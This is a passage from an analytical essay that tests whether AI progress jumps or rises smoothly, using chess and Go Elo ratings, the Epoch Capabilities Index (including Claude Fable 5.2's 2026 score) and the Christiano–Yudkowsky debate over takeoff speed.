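So the best available estimate is right at AI Impacts' threshold, with an error of several years. It also combines the gains of several versions. By Christiano's figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier. The trend was about one stone a year, so that version was at most a year ahead of it, and he credited one of its stones to hardware. Most of the lead came from later versions over the next two years. AI Impacts' method would measure each version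 against the previous one, so no single jump would be as large as the total.

ARK Invest, an investment firm, also arrived at ten years, using a chart of how often programs lost to professionals. It apparently didn't adjust for hardware, and it used loss rates rather than Elo, so its agreement with Christiano is probably a coincidence.

The past trend is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats a warning from David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, that early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom entered human tournaments. The earlier programs also came from small teams with little hardware, while DeepMind had a large team and a lot of hardware. Comparing Deep Blue with PC programs raises the same problem, but Deep Blue had predecessors of its own kind. AlphaGo had no such predecessors, so nobody knows how strong a well-funded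 Go project would have been in 2012.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Chess programs can play each other, but general-purpose AI models have no equivalent contest. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, but the best models soon solve nearly all the problems in any one set. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

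Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the calculation. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is Elo's expected-score curve with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The team fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, just as two chess programs can be compared by rating even if they haven't played each other.

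The scores alone don't determine the zero of the scale or the size of a point. According to Globaia, Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. This choice doesn't affect how many years a gain converts to, just as the level and stretch of a chess rating list don't.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on the index

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous high of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 5. Counting from that day, 0.18 years passed between the two models, so

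$$D = \frac{174 - 169}{14} - 0.18 = 0.36 - 0.18 = 0.18$$

Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of the trend, or slightly less if Astra came out before September 5.

For a ten-year discontinuity, the gain would have had to be

$$14 \times (10 + 0.18) \approx 143 \text{ points}$$

and the score about 312. Since the faster trend began, with a score of 137, the record has risen by only 37 points. Even the distance from StableLM 7B, a weak model of April 2023 with a score of 54, to Fable 5.2 is only 120 points.

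Ho and colleagues also related capability to task length, measured by how long people take to complete the task. At their rate of progress, the tasks that a model can complete become 7.6 times as long each year. Ten years of progress at once would multiply the length by about 640 million, turning a one-hour task into one of 73,000 years. The relationship can't be trusted that far out, but it gives some idea of how large a ten-year jump is when a trend is this fast.

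The index could hardly record such a jump anyway. A model that solved every problem on every benchmark would have no finite capability under the formula, for the same reason that a chess player who wins every game has no finite performance rating. Epoch AI has to replace a score of 100% with a slightly lower one, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that how this is done affects the results.

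A slower baseline lowers the bar but doesn't change the verdict:

| Baseline for the index | Previous rate (points per year) | Fable 5.2's discontinuity (years) | Gain needed for ten years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since April 2024 | 15 | 0.2 | 153 |
| Since September 2024 | 14 | 0.2 | 143 |
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 0.4 | 81 |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 0.7 | 61 |

The rates for the periods before and after April 2024 come from a separate analysis by Epoch AI, which warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

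A lead of two months is also too small to measure reliably. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, extends about three points either way. If the two latest models have independent errors of that size, the gap between them is uncertain by about four and a half points, or a third of a year. Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Lee had given Astra 166 instead of 169 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. With the lower score, Fable 5.2's lead doubles to 0.4 years.

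Bogaart and colleagues nevertheless call the jump notable, because Fable 5.2 is above the line that fitted reasoning models before Astra. If Astra is left out and the jump is measured from Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.2 is 0.4 years ahead. That may be worth an analyst's attention in a field where the record changes every few months, but it falls outside AI Impacts' size classes.

OpenAI's o1-mini made a larger jump in September 2024. It was one of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It scored 136.6, up from the previous record of 130, set in June 2024. The top score had risen by 3.0 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the June record, which puts o1-mini 2.0 years ahead of the trend. It is 0.9 years ahead if the trend is instead the six points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning. The faster trend also starts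 with o1-mini, much as jumps in AI Impacts' other series often came with a change in the rate of progress. But one analysis dates the change to April 2024, several months before o1-mini.

Here too, the result depends on the metric. Astra set no record on Lee's separate index for software engineering, where it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the institute's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index. When a model first meets that standard, the yes-or-no record will jump, as the record of beating the chess champion did in 1997, however much the index changes that month.

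### Two arguments from the chess graph

Analysts have drawn two different conclusions from the chess trend. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used a graph of Elo ratings to argue that exponential improvements in computer speed and algorithms sometimes produce slower-than-exponential improvements in performance. Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo represents exponential growth in quality. Others pointed out that the graph left out AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing successor to AlphaGo.

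The objection about units weakens this argument more than it weakens AI Impacts' result. AI Impacts' finding stays the same if performance is measured in odds and the trend is treated as exponential. The claim that performance grows more slowly than computing power no longer holds when performance is measured in odds, because the odds also grow exponentially.

The other argument is about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Astral Codex Ten, lists chess engines among Christiano's favorite examples of gradual progress and AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress. Christiano expects that before an invention transforms the world, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse version and people will have noticed it. He still puts the chance of a fast transition at about one in three.

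In their 2021 discussion, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought the graph of chess engine quality looked like, and whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope rose somewhat at Deep Blue, leveled off, and then jumped with DeepMind's Alpha systems. He added that he had no strong opinion about chess, and that DeepMind had been aiming for generality more than playing strength.

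How good the guess was depends on which machines one counts:

| Yudkowsky's guess | Best program on a standard PC | Best machine at any price |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper at Deep Blue | 81 points in 1997, nearly all from a faster PC | About 198 points in 1997, very uncertain |
| Flat afterwards | 52 points a year from 1997 to 2007 | Perhaps no gain until 2006 |
| Jump with the Alpha systems | 44 points in 2020, then 13 in three years | About 100 points for AlphaZero in 2017 |

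For the Swedish list, the guess is wrong on all three counts. For the best machine at any price, the first two parts look reasonable. PC programs passed Deep Blue's rating only in 2006, so the record may have stood still for nine years. (Another special-purpose machine could have beaten it sooner.)

The last part fails either way. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by 64 points to 36 in 2017, which corresponds to a rating about 100 Elo points higher than its opponent's. That is less than two years of progress at the Swedish rate, even before subtracting the time since Stockfish 8 appeared. The top Swedish rating rose by 96 points in 2018, just after AlphaZero's match, and on a graph this could be mistaken for the predicted jump. The leader that year was Stockfish 9, which had no neural network, and SSDF had recently upgraded its test machines.

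Christiano linked to the Swedish ratings but thought their last point showed only a first version of neural-network evaluation, and he wanted to see at least one more point after programmers had refined it. The list now has three more points, and they show no sign of a delayed jump. However, frequent draws between the top engines may hide some of the networks' improvement.

Christiano attributes the difference between chess and Go to the amount of effort that went into each. Few people had worked seriously on Go, so a well-funded team could make rapid progress. In a field with heavy investment, people find the easy improvements early and later gains are small. He calls the first kind of progress "innovation" and the second "industry", and expects AI to look more like industry as it grows. The ratings fit this explanation, but two games are a small sample, and a chart of playing strength contains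 no data on effort. The chart also doesn't show whether a future AI system will be the first of its kind, as AlphaGo was, or one more improvement in a crowded field.

### Metrics chosen after the fact

Yudkowsky objected more generally that people who like smooth graphs can always look back over an industry and find some measure that happened to rise smoothly. He suggested that even for nuclear weapons, a graph of destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry might appear to continue the earlier trend. He suspected that Christiano's "stones" were such a measure.

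Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Neither step is a jump relative to an exponential trend, but the step to 200 is 11 years ahead of a straight-line trend. Someone who identifies the right scale afterwards can correctly call the history gradual, but that would not have helped the people living through it.

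An analyst has the same freedom in choosing the group and the period. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight before the Wright brothers, but many were working on flight, counting balloons and airships. The analyst can therefore present the first airplane as a surprise in a neglected field or as one more advance in a busy one. The size of Deep Blue's lead in chess also depends on which group and period the analyst chooses.

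One way to meet the objection is to choose the metric before the event, which is how Christiano answered the charge about stones. His unit was a fixed difference in Elo, and his graph of progress in Go predated AlphaGo. This didn't make AlphaGo look predictable. In the same conversation, he raised his estimate of its lead from about five years to about ten, so the metric could give an answer he hadn't wanted.

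The Epoch index offers another test. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a capability of 4.4 by October 2028, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Converted to index points, their forecast for November 2026 is about 166. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is therefore about 0.6 years ahead of the trend, which Ho and colleagues could not have fitted to that score. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed its method and recalculated the scores, which also makes the index less stable than a rating list whose published values are left unchanged.

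By this standard, the Swedish list is a strong choice. SSDF had settled on its unit decades before AI Impacts looked for jumps, and its members weren't trying to show that progress was smooth. AI Impacts also used the whole period available and the same ten-year threshold as in its other case studies. The ratings for 2019 to 2023 came after AI Impacts' data ended, so they couldn't have influenced the choice of list. None of those five years was ahead of the trend.

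But AI Impacts didn't choose in advance. Grace had already graphed the Swedish ratings in 2013, and the group assumed a straight line after looking at the data. AI Impacts' preference for metrics with readily available data may also favor smooth trends. A club that tests dozens of commercial programs a year for decades produces a long series of ratings, while a single machine that plays 12 games against the world champion and is then retired does not.

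The choice of subjects had the opposite effect, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the known examples of continuous change weren't handpicked. AI Impacts' collection supports him on that point, but more than half of its trends had a jump of ten years or more. He was defending a narrower claim about technologies with large economic effects, and the collection doesn't separate those from other technologies.

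The charge of choosing a convenient metric is weak for programs that ran on standard PCs. It is stronger when someone uses the result to argue that Deep Blue was not a jump, because that conclusion depends on treating commercial programs as the relevant group, a choice AI Impacts made more than 20 years after the match.
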